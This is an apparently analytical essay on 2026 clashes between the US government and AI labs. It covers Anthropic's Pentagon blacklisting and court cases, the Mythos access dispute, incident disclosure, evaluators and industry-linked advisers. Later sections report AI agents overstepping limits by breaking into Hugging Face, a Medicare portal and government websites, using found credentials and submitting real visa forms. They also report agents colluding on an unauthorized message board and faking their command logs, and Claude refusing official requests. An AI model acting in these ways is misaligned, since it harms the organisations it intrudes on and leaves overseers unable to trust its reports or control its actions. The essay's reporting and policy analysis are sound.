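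Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

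Agencies began to comply the same day. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. State Department staff were told to cancel everything "ASAP". The Treasury followed on Monday. The president acted without a new law or a hearing, and he announced the penalty on social media before the Pentagon wrote down its reasons.

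The Pentagon had modest leverage over Anthropic as a customer, and far more through its ability to frighten the company's other customers. Its $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year over two years. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, because defence contractors would have to leave too. More than a hundred corporate customers asked what the measures meant for them, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

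The formal designation came on 3 March. The next day Michael, whose memo had just described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, wrote to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here." Judge Lin thought it plausible that the government would have made a quiet deal after publicly punishing the company. If so, the ban was partly a failed bargaining move.

### What the courts blocked and what they allowed

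Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Section 3252 lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems. The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation, the president's order and the contractor boycott in California. It challenged the designation under the 2018 act in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

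In the California case, the government made concessions before it lost. Hegseth had announced that contractors must have no dealings with Anthropic, but government lawyers told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Under the section 3252 designation, contractors could even use it as a tool for writing software for military systems. The law firm Wiley lists these concessions in Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

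Judge Lin suspended all the California measures on 26 March, 27 days after the ban, and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Section 3252 concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and it did not allow Hegseth to order a boycott. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its only remaining claim was that Anthropic could no longer be trusted, and the Pentagon's memo had based this on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government planned to appeal, according to *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026).

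Even in Judge Lin's court, Anthropic did not win on every claim. She rejected its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she stressed that the Pentagon could always choose a different supplier.

Anthropic lost the Washington case. In April the judges declined to suspend the second designation while they considered it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September they upheld it by two votes to one in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, according to the Associated Press report in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. But they read the 2018 law as applying to a supplier's conduct, without requiring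 a bad motive. They reasoned that because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would add more and block tasks the military considered necessary.

By then, government lawyers had dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after installation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply an altered update. The judges also cited cases in which Claude had refused official requests, although Anthropic had since fixed the problem.

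Anthropic's evidence on this point is good but not conclusive. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before anyone relies on it, and Judge Lin noted that the government never explained why those tests would miss a problem. But nobody can yet rule out that a real model has a hidden loyalty that every test misses, as in Kastner's story. The Pentagon designated only Anthropic, the supplier that had argued with it, although this concern applies to all AI suppliers.

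| Measure | What it would have done | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President's order | Ended all federal use of Anthropic's products | Judge Lin ruled that agencies acted unlawfully in carrying it out |
| Hegseth's boycott | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Judge Lin ruled that he had no authority for it |
| Section 3252 designation | Kept Anthropic out of sensitive military systems | Judge Lin ruled it unlawful |
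| Designation under the 2018 law | Keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, including contractors' work for it | Upheld 2–1; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

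The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude without the surviving designation, which also covers contractors' work for the department. The reasoning behind the designation could apply to any lab that restricts its models. If the ruling stands, the next company to refuse a demand will know that the Pentagon can exclude it without showing that the company meant any harm.

### How a rival's signature weakened the refusal

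Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. In an internal memo that day, which the press later obtained, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". Elon Musk's xAI also accepted the Pentagon's terms. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that Google followed in the spring, agreeing to classified work for "any lawful governmental purpose", and describes OpenAI's and xAI's terms as the same.

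Anthropic could deprive the Pentagon only of the difference in value between Claude and the next-best model. Suppose, in invented units, that Claude is worth 100 to the Pentagon and a competitor's model is worth 90. If every lab refuses the same two uses, the Pentagon must either accept the limits or lose all 100. Once the competitor agrees to allow those uses, the Pentagon can reject Anthropic's limits and lose only 10, plus the disruption of switching. If that disruption amounts to 30, the Pentagon loses 40 at first, but only 10 once the switch is complete.

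The Pentagon was slow to stop using Claude. In March it gave its staff 180 days to remove the model. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that in June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon also used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for war or for its supply chain. If he is right, the Pentagon took less than nine months to remove a model it had recently considered exquisite. Its dependence on one supplier made the year difficult, but did not let Anthropic veto its decisions.

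OpenAI maintains that it kept much the same limits as Anthropic. In principles published in July, it said its Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These prohibitions seem to conflict with permission for every lawful use, unless they mostly restate the law or leave the Pentagon to interpret them. OpenAI's summary doesn't show whether its limits are as strict as Anthropic's were. If they are, the Pentagon gave OpenAI the terms it punished Anthropic for requesting, and Judge Lin was right that the real offence was public criticism. If they are weaker, the Pentagon got the terms it wanted by changing supplier.

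Employees did not stop the competing deals. Some Google staff were furious about theirs, and people from OpenAI and Google filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic. In *AI 2027*, protests by OpenBrain's employees save its chief executive from the White House. A lab's staff can do more to protect their own employer than to prevent a competitor from taking its place. (On the morning of its deal, Google did drop out of a Pentagon contest to build swarms of autonomous drones, so a company that signs broad terms can still turn down particular work.)

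### The request to hold back Mythos

On 7 April, twelve days after Judge Lin's first ruling, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. It gave the model only to selected partners for defensive work, after briefing senior officials. Later that spring, the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access further, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Transformer. Officials worried that the model's hacking ability would reach the wrong people. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more customers without reducing the government's own access.

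No law specifically authorized the White House to block the release of a model, and the White House had set no threshold for doing so. Transformer thinks Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but that the threat of making a bad relationship worse gave the request force. Anthropic could gain or lose a good deal that month depending on how officials felt about it. One designation was still in force, with a hearing due on 19 May, and the White House was reportedly writing guidance that would let agencies use Mythos.

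Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". An ordinary licensing law would name the office that decides and the conditions it applies, and it would let a company appeal. Under the White House's version, a lab couldn't know in advance which models needed permission. It also couldn't easily sue, because there was only a request and no order for a judge to strike down. Trump's ban in February was public and formal, and a court suspended most of it within a month. An informal request may therefore be more useful to a president than a formal ban, even though it has a weaker legal basis.

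Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, agrees that a private company should not decide alone who gets such a model. But he objects to the government improvising, which he thinks it did because Congress and the states failed to act in time. A 2 June executive order on AI and cybersecurity has since provided for testing by the National Security Agency (NSA), but participation is voluntary for companies.

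The request is weaker evidence of state power than it looks, because Anthropic had already chosen to restrict Mythos. How much Anthropic gave up depends on how soon it had planned to let in more customers. Complying was a real concession if it had planned to do so in May, but not if it had planned to wait until winter. If officials were right about the computing shortage, it would have delayed wider access anyway.

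### Agencies that still wanted the model

Within weeks of the ban, parts of the government were trying to obtain Anthropic's newest product, Mythos. Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials on 17 April. According to news reports from about that time, which Judge Lin cites, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and the NSA and NASA were already using it. The NSA is part of the department that had declared Anthropic a security risk. The NSA's testers were reportedly impressed by how quickly Mythos found flaws, in the same week that Hegseth called Amodei "an ideological lunatic". In May, Michael explained this by calling Mythos "a separate national security moment" for the whole government to handle.

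Administration officials never fully agreed about the blacklist. In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed it after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). On 20 November Michael said Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk because it would not let the military use its software for battlefield management or weapons development. The limits he described are much broader than the two exclusions in the court record, which Anthropic kept when it agreed to drop most of its other restrictions.

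Eleven days later, Anthropic opened a newer version, Claude Mythos 5.2, to public-sector security teams on Amazon's cloud service for the US government, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Approved customers can use it there even on work covered by the export rules for weapons technology. Some participants in the earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July, although Anthropic has not published how serious they were or how many have been fixed. The president had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products nine months earlier, and their security teams now had to pass the company's own verification programme to get access to the new model. Two days after the release, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* listed Anthropic among the companies discussing the September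 accord with White House officials.

The dispute hardly damaged Anthropic's standing with investors. In the spring they were discussing a funding round that would value it at more than $900 billion. When it listed its shares on 19 November, it raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a stock-market debut, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is about 400 times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement. Anthropic estimates that its exclusion cost it billions in lost business, but no court has awarded it damages.

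Anthropic's success doesn't show that the government's threats were empty. When government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen and it still had its federal contracts, Judge Lin replied that her injunction was the reason. Without it, the boycott would have run through the spring and summer, and customers who were only asking nervous questions in March might have left. A smaller lab that sold mostly to defence contractors or was about to run out of money might not have survived the 27 days. Even as a listed company, Anthropic is exposed to what officials say about it. On the morning of Michael's interview, its shares traded about 10% below the previous day's close, though they had already been falling.

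### Whose preference prevailed

| Decision | What each side wanted | Who held the information | What each could withhold | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2026: allow all lawful uses? | Pentagon: no limits beyond the law. Anthropic: two exclusions | Anthropic on Claude's reliability, Pentagon on how it used Claude | Pentagon: contracts. Anthropic: Claude | Neither (they parted) |
| Feb: ban Anthropic across government and among contractors? | President and Hegseth: a public penalty. Anthropic: to keep its customers | Mostly shared | Government: access to customers. Anthropic: little, so it sued | Company, in court |
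| March: exclude Claude from Pentagon work? | Pentagon: exclusion. Anthropic: to remain eligible | Anthropic on training, Pentagon on its own tests | Pentagon: approval as a supplier | State, unless the full court reverses |
| Spring: keep Mythos to a small group? | White House: no wider access. Anthropic: limited access, at least at first | Anthropic, with some testing by the NSA | White House: goodwill. Anthropic: Mythos | State, perhaps with Anthropic's agreement |
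| Spring onward: let agencies use Mythos? | Several agencies and Anthropic: yes. Pentagon leaders: hostile to the company | Anthropic and the agencies testing it | Agencies: their custom. Anthropic: access | Company, with the agencies' agreement |

Neither the government nor Anthropic could force the other to accept its terms. Both could walk away, and the Pentagon could do without Anthropic because other labs had signed. The government can evidently punish a frontier company within days under existing laws, but a court can undo much of the punishment if the company has the money and patience to sue. None of this amounts to capture, since Anthropic used the courts and the market openly and did not get the policy it wanted from the Pentagon.

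*AI 2027* did not anticipate a president acting against a leading lab in this way, and its president protects OpenBrain. It correctly predicted that a defence contract would be one of the government's main levers, but OpenBrain never rejects the terms. Aschenbrenner was right that officials would not leave military AI to the judgment of a startup. He also expected the labs to join the national effort more or less willingly. Three of them did in this case, but one did not.

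The closest match is *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, in which a rival lab gains from the president's move against OpenBrain, much as OpenAI gained from the ban on Anthropic. The story dates from 2026, so it counts for less as a forecast than one from 2025 would. It also leaves out the lawsuits, and its president is trying to stop a dangerous model, whereas Trump and Hegseth were trying to remove Anthropic's limits on a model they wanted. The AI Futures Project's tabletop games are closer in this respect, because presidents and companies usually end up fighting for power in them, whatever starts the fight.

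In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain hides its doubts when the president asks about military use. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business after he refused to set that doubt aside. Executives at other labs who saw this have less reason to be candid when an official asks them.

Forethought's recommended safeguards include having several military suppliers and giving either side a contractual veto, but these two worked against each other in this case. Because the Pentagon had several suppliers, it could drop the one that claimed a veto. A supplier's veto will bind the government only if the other suppliers insist on it too, or if Congress writes it into law.

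## What officials know only because companies tell them

In *AI 2027*, officials accept OpenBrain's briefings because they have no good way to check them. Events in 2026 tested that assumption. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and entered other organizations' computers, including some that belonged to governments. Each time, someone had to notice the intrusion and then tell the officials responsible.

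### Who noticed, and when governments heard

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report. It told the European Commission before it told the public. Anthropic did the same after its Claude models entered three organizations' systems during security tests. Commission officials confirmed both disclosures on 31 July, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

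OpenAI took 83 days to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. The agent was researching medical spending when it broke in early on 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, so the company took up to 54 days to notice it and at least another 29 to report it. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody there read the message for almost 36 hours.

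The government then lost more time. Services Australia rated the impact as low, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute were not told until nine days after the email. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

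OpenAI's agents also misused American government websites that summer. One fetched public data from the Census Bureau by logging in with credentials it had found online, and others posted public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission on an online forum. OpenAI confirmed both incidents in September, saying that neither was a breach and that it had notified the agencies "in recent weeks", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. Researchers at Transluce, an AI security firm, reported a third case, in which an agent tried and failed to hack the Education Department's website. OpenAI was still investigating that case.

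An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It did this once in May and 19 times in August. Anthropic told the department on 8 October, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan 2026). The department had processed none of the applications.

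| Incident | Who noticed | How a government heard | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI told the European Commission before going public | At most 18 days |
| Medicare portal, 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | OpenAI emailed on 10 September | 83 days |
| US agency websites, summer | OpenAI; Transluce for the Education Department | OpenAI told the agencies, apparently in September | OpenAI gave no exact dates |
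| Visa forms, May and August | Anthropic | Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October | 130–160 days for the form in May, 38–68 for those in August |

As far as the public record shows, no government was the first to notice an agent misusing that government's systems. But the companies did not always know about the incidents either. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of old records for incidents, which costs more than $500,000 a day, and has notified over 100 organizations. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, and that she had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). OpenAI had the evidence for months before it looked, unlike OpenBrain in *AI 2027*, which hides doubts it already has.

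### Outside evaluators and who lets them in

The American evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that grew out of the AI Safety Institute in *AI 2027*. In the autumn it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match President Trump's preferred term for AI. It gets access to models through agreements with the companies. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and companies often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. No federal law requires companies to take part, so a company could presumably stop.

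These tests can find things that a company has missed. In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI wrote in September that it had at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but CAISI had combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time.

CAISSI is very small for this job. It gets $10 million a year from Congress and the Commerce Department, about what OpenAI spends in 20 days searching its old records. AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the government hired and fired one director within days in April, that his successor resigned a few months later, and that nobody has held the post permanently since. The center has also stopped publishing its findings. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, which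 counts against the idea that the labs keep it underfunded. The labs might still prefer a better-funded center whose tests are voluntary to a regulator that could demand their models.

Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on the companies' consent, though its budget of roughly $80 million is about eight times CAISI's. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had produced more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse. By May 2026 the institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos, while the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic and could not say whether it would get access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* treats this as a sign of the companies' power over European regulators.

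The British institute's expertise got it further than the Commission's legal power did, which is odd because the EU had passed an AI law and Britain had not. Anthropic may have preferred an examiner that could not fine it. It may also have preferred one with a record of handling such models, because a leak of Mythos would have been dangerous and the Commission's spokesman couldn't say what precautions his colleagues would take.

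Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face attack. They took no payment. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports their finding that more than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that agents had successfully faked the record of the commands they ran in roughly 7% of the transcripts examined. OpenAI's first public account, in July, had not made that scale clear. But OpenAI published its own report on the same day as METR, so nobody can tell how much it would have disclosed without the outside investigation.

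OpenAI limited METR's access. The researchers mostly studied one week, although the agents had used such boards since May. They did not examine how OpenAI ran its own investigation or establish when the company first knew, and they could not question the main model involved. AP notes that the labs can restrict what private evaluators see and stop working with them. The auditors that the companies promised in September to bring in could face the same problem, since Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes that promise as voluntary.

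The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates its case when it argues that claims about AI safety rest "entirely" on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose. Two governments run their own tests, and Transluce reported the Education Department case while OpenAI was still looking into it. An agent that acts on the open internet may leave traces that any outsider can find. But when a test stays inside a company's computers, everyone on this list needs the company to give them access.

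### When the evaluator works for a customer

Control over evaluation and incident reports has been moving toward the White House and the security agencies. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that in October the administration planned to have three senior CAISSI officials report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. That month the president's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic, to design a process for labs to report incidents. The NSA, which has used Mythos, helped write the government's first guidance on such incidents through its Super Intelligence Security Center, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

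An agency that uses a model has good reasons to test it well, because it will suffer if the model fails, but it has fewer reasons to publish what it finds. An enemy can exploit a flaw in a system that the military relies on, and news of a flaw could delay a model that the agency wants. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that treating model safety as a matter of national security favours secrecy and pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights aside.

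Others told AP that working closer to the president could bring the center prominence and perhaps money. Some tests also need classified knowledge, such as knowledge of weapons, and the Commerce Department could not do them well alone. The evidence that the move has already silenced the center is weak. Its reports had stopped by August, before the plan became public, although Reuters relays that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two White House officials to help manage the center around April. Poor leadership and departures could explain the silence equally well.

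Michael's role is the harder problem. A lab that reports a failure through his process gives evidence to a department that may be its customer or its opponent in court. The Pentagon already accuses Anthropic of being unreliable, and Anthropic could seem to confirm this by staying silent about a failure, but reporting one gives the Pentagon an example to cite. A reporting office that awards no contracts would avoid this problem.

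### Three attempts to compel answers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, opened an inquiry into AI companies in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that on 14 October the FTC sent the two companies civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, for documents about safety incidents, privacy and safeguards. If a company contests a demand, the FTC must persuade a court to enforce it. The demands come before any complaint and don't mean that the FTC has found a violation.

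Congress has mostly relied on asking companies for information. House members requested OpenAI's internal logs of the Hugging Face incident by 24 August and received some of them a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). Representative Greg Casar complained that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent the company 16 questions and asked for answers by 1 October. The questions covered every escape from its test environments since its founding and why it kept testing after it saw agents misbehave. OpenAI publicly replied to him and another senator that it had already investigated and published a detailed report, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging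 Face breach* (2026).

Hawley's letter does not compel an answer, and he may soon lose the power to follow it with a subpoena. Democrats won both chambers in November, so a Republican will presumably not chair the subcommittee after January. The next chair could continue the inquiry or drop it. Democrats who received only part of the logs while in the minority will then be able to issue subpoenas, if enough of them still want to.

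The European Commission's AI Office gained power over general-purpose models on 2 August under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company that gives misleading answers risks a fine, and the office can go on to run its own evaluation of a model. On 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices since.

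In early December, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). Fines could reach 3% of annual sales. The companies have a serious defence, because the AI Act exempts some research and the agents escaped during internal tests. The Commission may answer that the companies failed to assess the risks of that research. The exemption could leave European regulators with much the same gap that OpenBrain's definition of deployment leaves the British in *AI 2027*.

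| Decision | What each side wanted | Who held the information | What each could withhold | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug–Sept: tell Australia about Medicare at once? | Australia: prompt notice. OpenAI: more facts first | OpenAI | OpenAI: the fact of the breach. Australia: nothing, until it knew | Company |
| Aug: give House members the logs? | Members: the logs by 24 August. OpenAI: its own report and chosen visitors | OpenAI | OpenAI: the logs. Members: little without a majority | Company, mostly |
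| Oct: must labs report incidents? | White House: immediate reports. Labs: no joint position | Labs | White House: contracts and goodwill. Labs: incidents nobody else has seen | State on paper |
| Autumn: answer the Commission fully? | Commission: a full account. Companies: no stated objection | Companies | Commission: fines. Companies: detail | Undecided |

### Ignorance, reliance and belief

Scenarios tend to conflate three ways officials can depend on a company. Officials may not know something has happened unless the company tells them, they may know but need the company to explain it, or they may believe the company's explanation. Only the third is deference, and the first two can badly harm a government even if it distrusts everything the company says.

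The Australian government did not know about the incident from June to September, and then relied on OpenAI for information about it. A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September said there was no evidence that patient-level records, personal information or credentials had leaked, or that anyone still had access. OpenAI's email had made the same points in nearly the same order, and the agency's staff were still reading logs to find out whether they were true. Ministers were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September.

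However, Services Australia had its own testers confirm the flaw instead of simply accepting the company's word, and it took the portal offline a week before that briefing. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that OpenAI had taken "way too long", and said an inquiry would examine whether it could face criminal charges and why Australia's own agencies had missed the breach (KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026)). A week earlier, the minister's briefing had described the breach as low impact, with no regulatory implications. If anyone deferred to the company, it was the officials behind the briefing rather than the politicians.

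Scenarios rarely consider officials who distrust the industry's warnings, as the Commission does. Virkkunen suggested that warnings about human extinction could be marketing, though she added that a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't sell it (AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). The president in *AI 2027* accepts a reassurance he cannot check. A regulator who cannot check a warning may instead dismiss it, and then nobody would act on a lab's sincere report of danger.

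The American executive most resembles the fictional one. It has endorsed what the president calls "self-policing", and AP reports that it has not explained how it will monitor the companies. But it has chosen much of its dependence, since a government that can afford $200 million for one company's military agreement could afford more than $10 million to test every company's models. Officials may keep the testing center small because they trust the labs, which would be deference, but the reason could equally be neglect or dislike of regulation. The public evidence doesn't settle which.

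Defenders of the labs can reply, with considerable justification, that the companies themselves raised the alarm. A company trying to capture its overseers would be unlikely to give them this information. Without OpenAI's email, Albanese would have had nothing to complain about, and Anthropic's report about the visa forms led the Super Intelligence Force to demand, within a day, that every developer disclose incidents.

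Still, outside events influenced the labs' disclosures. OpenAI found the Australian breach during a review that began after the Hugging Face attack, which the victim had already made public. OpenAI could also choose when to disclose, to whom and in what words. The incidents on record are the ones that somebody found and reported, so we can infer little from them about how many remain hidden.

Officials could estimate how many incidents go unreported if outsiders searched for them independently. Suppose a lab reports 40 incidents, and researchers who have not seen its list find ten. If eight of those ten are on the list, the lab has reported about 80% of all incidents, and the total is around 50. If only two are on it, the total is nearer 200. The estimate will probably be too low, because conspicuous incidents are likely to be found by both the lab and the researchers. Even so, a regulator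 would learn more about the company's candour from it than from another briefing.

The October demand for reports is nominally mandatory but came with no stated penalty for failing to report. In November the task force urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report serious incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Dal Bó's model supports such a reward, but the reward works best when a lab has much to lose by staying silent. A lab risks very little by leaving out information that nobody else can find.

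## Officials who come from the AI industry and go to it

A government that doesn't want to depend on a lab's briefings can hire people who have built AI systems or invested in them. In *AI 2027*, the president has such advisers when he decides not to nationalize OpenBrain, but the story doesn't give their names, employers or investments. Predicting such advisers was safe in April 2025, because President Trump had already put technology investors in charge of AI policy. The real advisers' ethics filings and meetings are better evidence of their interests than of their effect on policy.

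### The president's advisers and what they owned

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, hosted a $12 million fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco mansion in 2024. That December, Trump named him "AI and crypto czar". Sacks worked as a special government employee, a status for temporary advisers who serve at most 130 days a year and may keep a private job. He took no government salary and remained a partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. In September 2025, eight members of Congress pointed out to him in a letter that someone who had worked every business day since the inauguration would have reached the limit on 25 July (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). Craft said he split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. He stepped down in March 2026, saying his time as a special employee had run out, according to Reuters.

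A criminal law bars federal employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, unless they get a waiver. Sacks got two waivers in March 2025. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes the crypto waiver, which covers matters "of general applicability", meaning rules for the whole industry rather than, say, a contract with one company. The White House said he had sold or was selling over 99% of the holdings that might raise a conflict, including stakes in Meta, Amazon and xAI.

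The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) counted 708 technology investments that David Sacks still held, directly or through Craft Ventures, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI. The White House had classed 438 of those companies as software or hardware makers, although they advertise AI products or have AI in their names. The count means little without the value of each stake, which the public filings omit.

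Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments at substantial cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had found no conflict in his firm's holdings. He may well have lost money on those sales, but his policies could still have raised the value of what he kept.

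Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He helped write the AI Action Plan of July 2025 and an executive order against state AI laws. His old firm had lobbied for the order. He left at the end of June 2026 to start an outside institution on technology policy, and Sacks said he would keep advising the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Trump AI policy adviser Krishnan is giving up White House role*.

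Michael Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He was previously a managing director at Scale AI, which prepares training data for labs. Unlike Sacks, he is a full-time, Senate-confirmed official, so he couldn't keep his old job.

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips train most frontier models. He advised the president informally until March 2026, when Trump appointed him to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, chaired by Sacks and Kratsios. The first 13 members included one university researcher and at least nine billionaires, according to Scientific American. One of them, David Friedberg, co-hosts a podcast with Sacks. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Google co-founder Sergey Brin also got seats. Trump left out Elon Musk and Sam Altman (Goldman, 2026, *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*), and the list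 included nobody from Anthropic.

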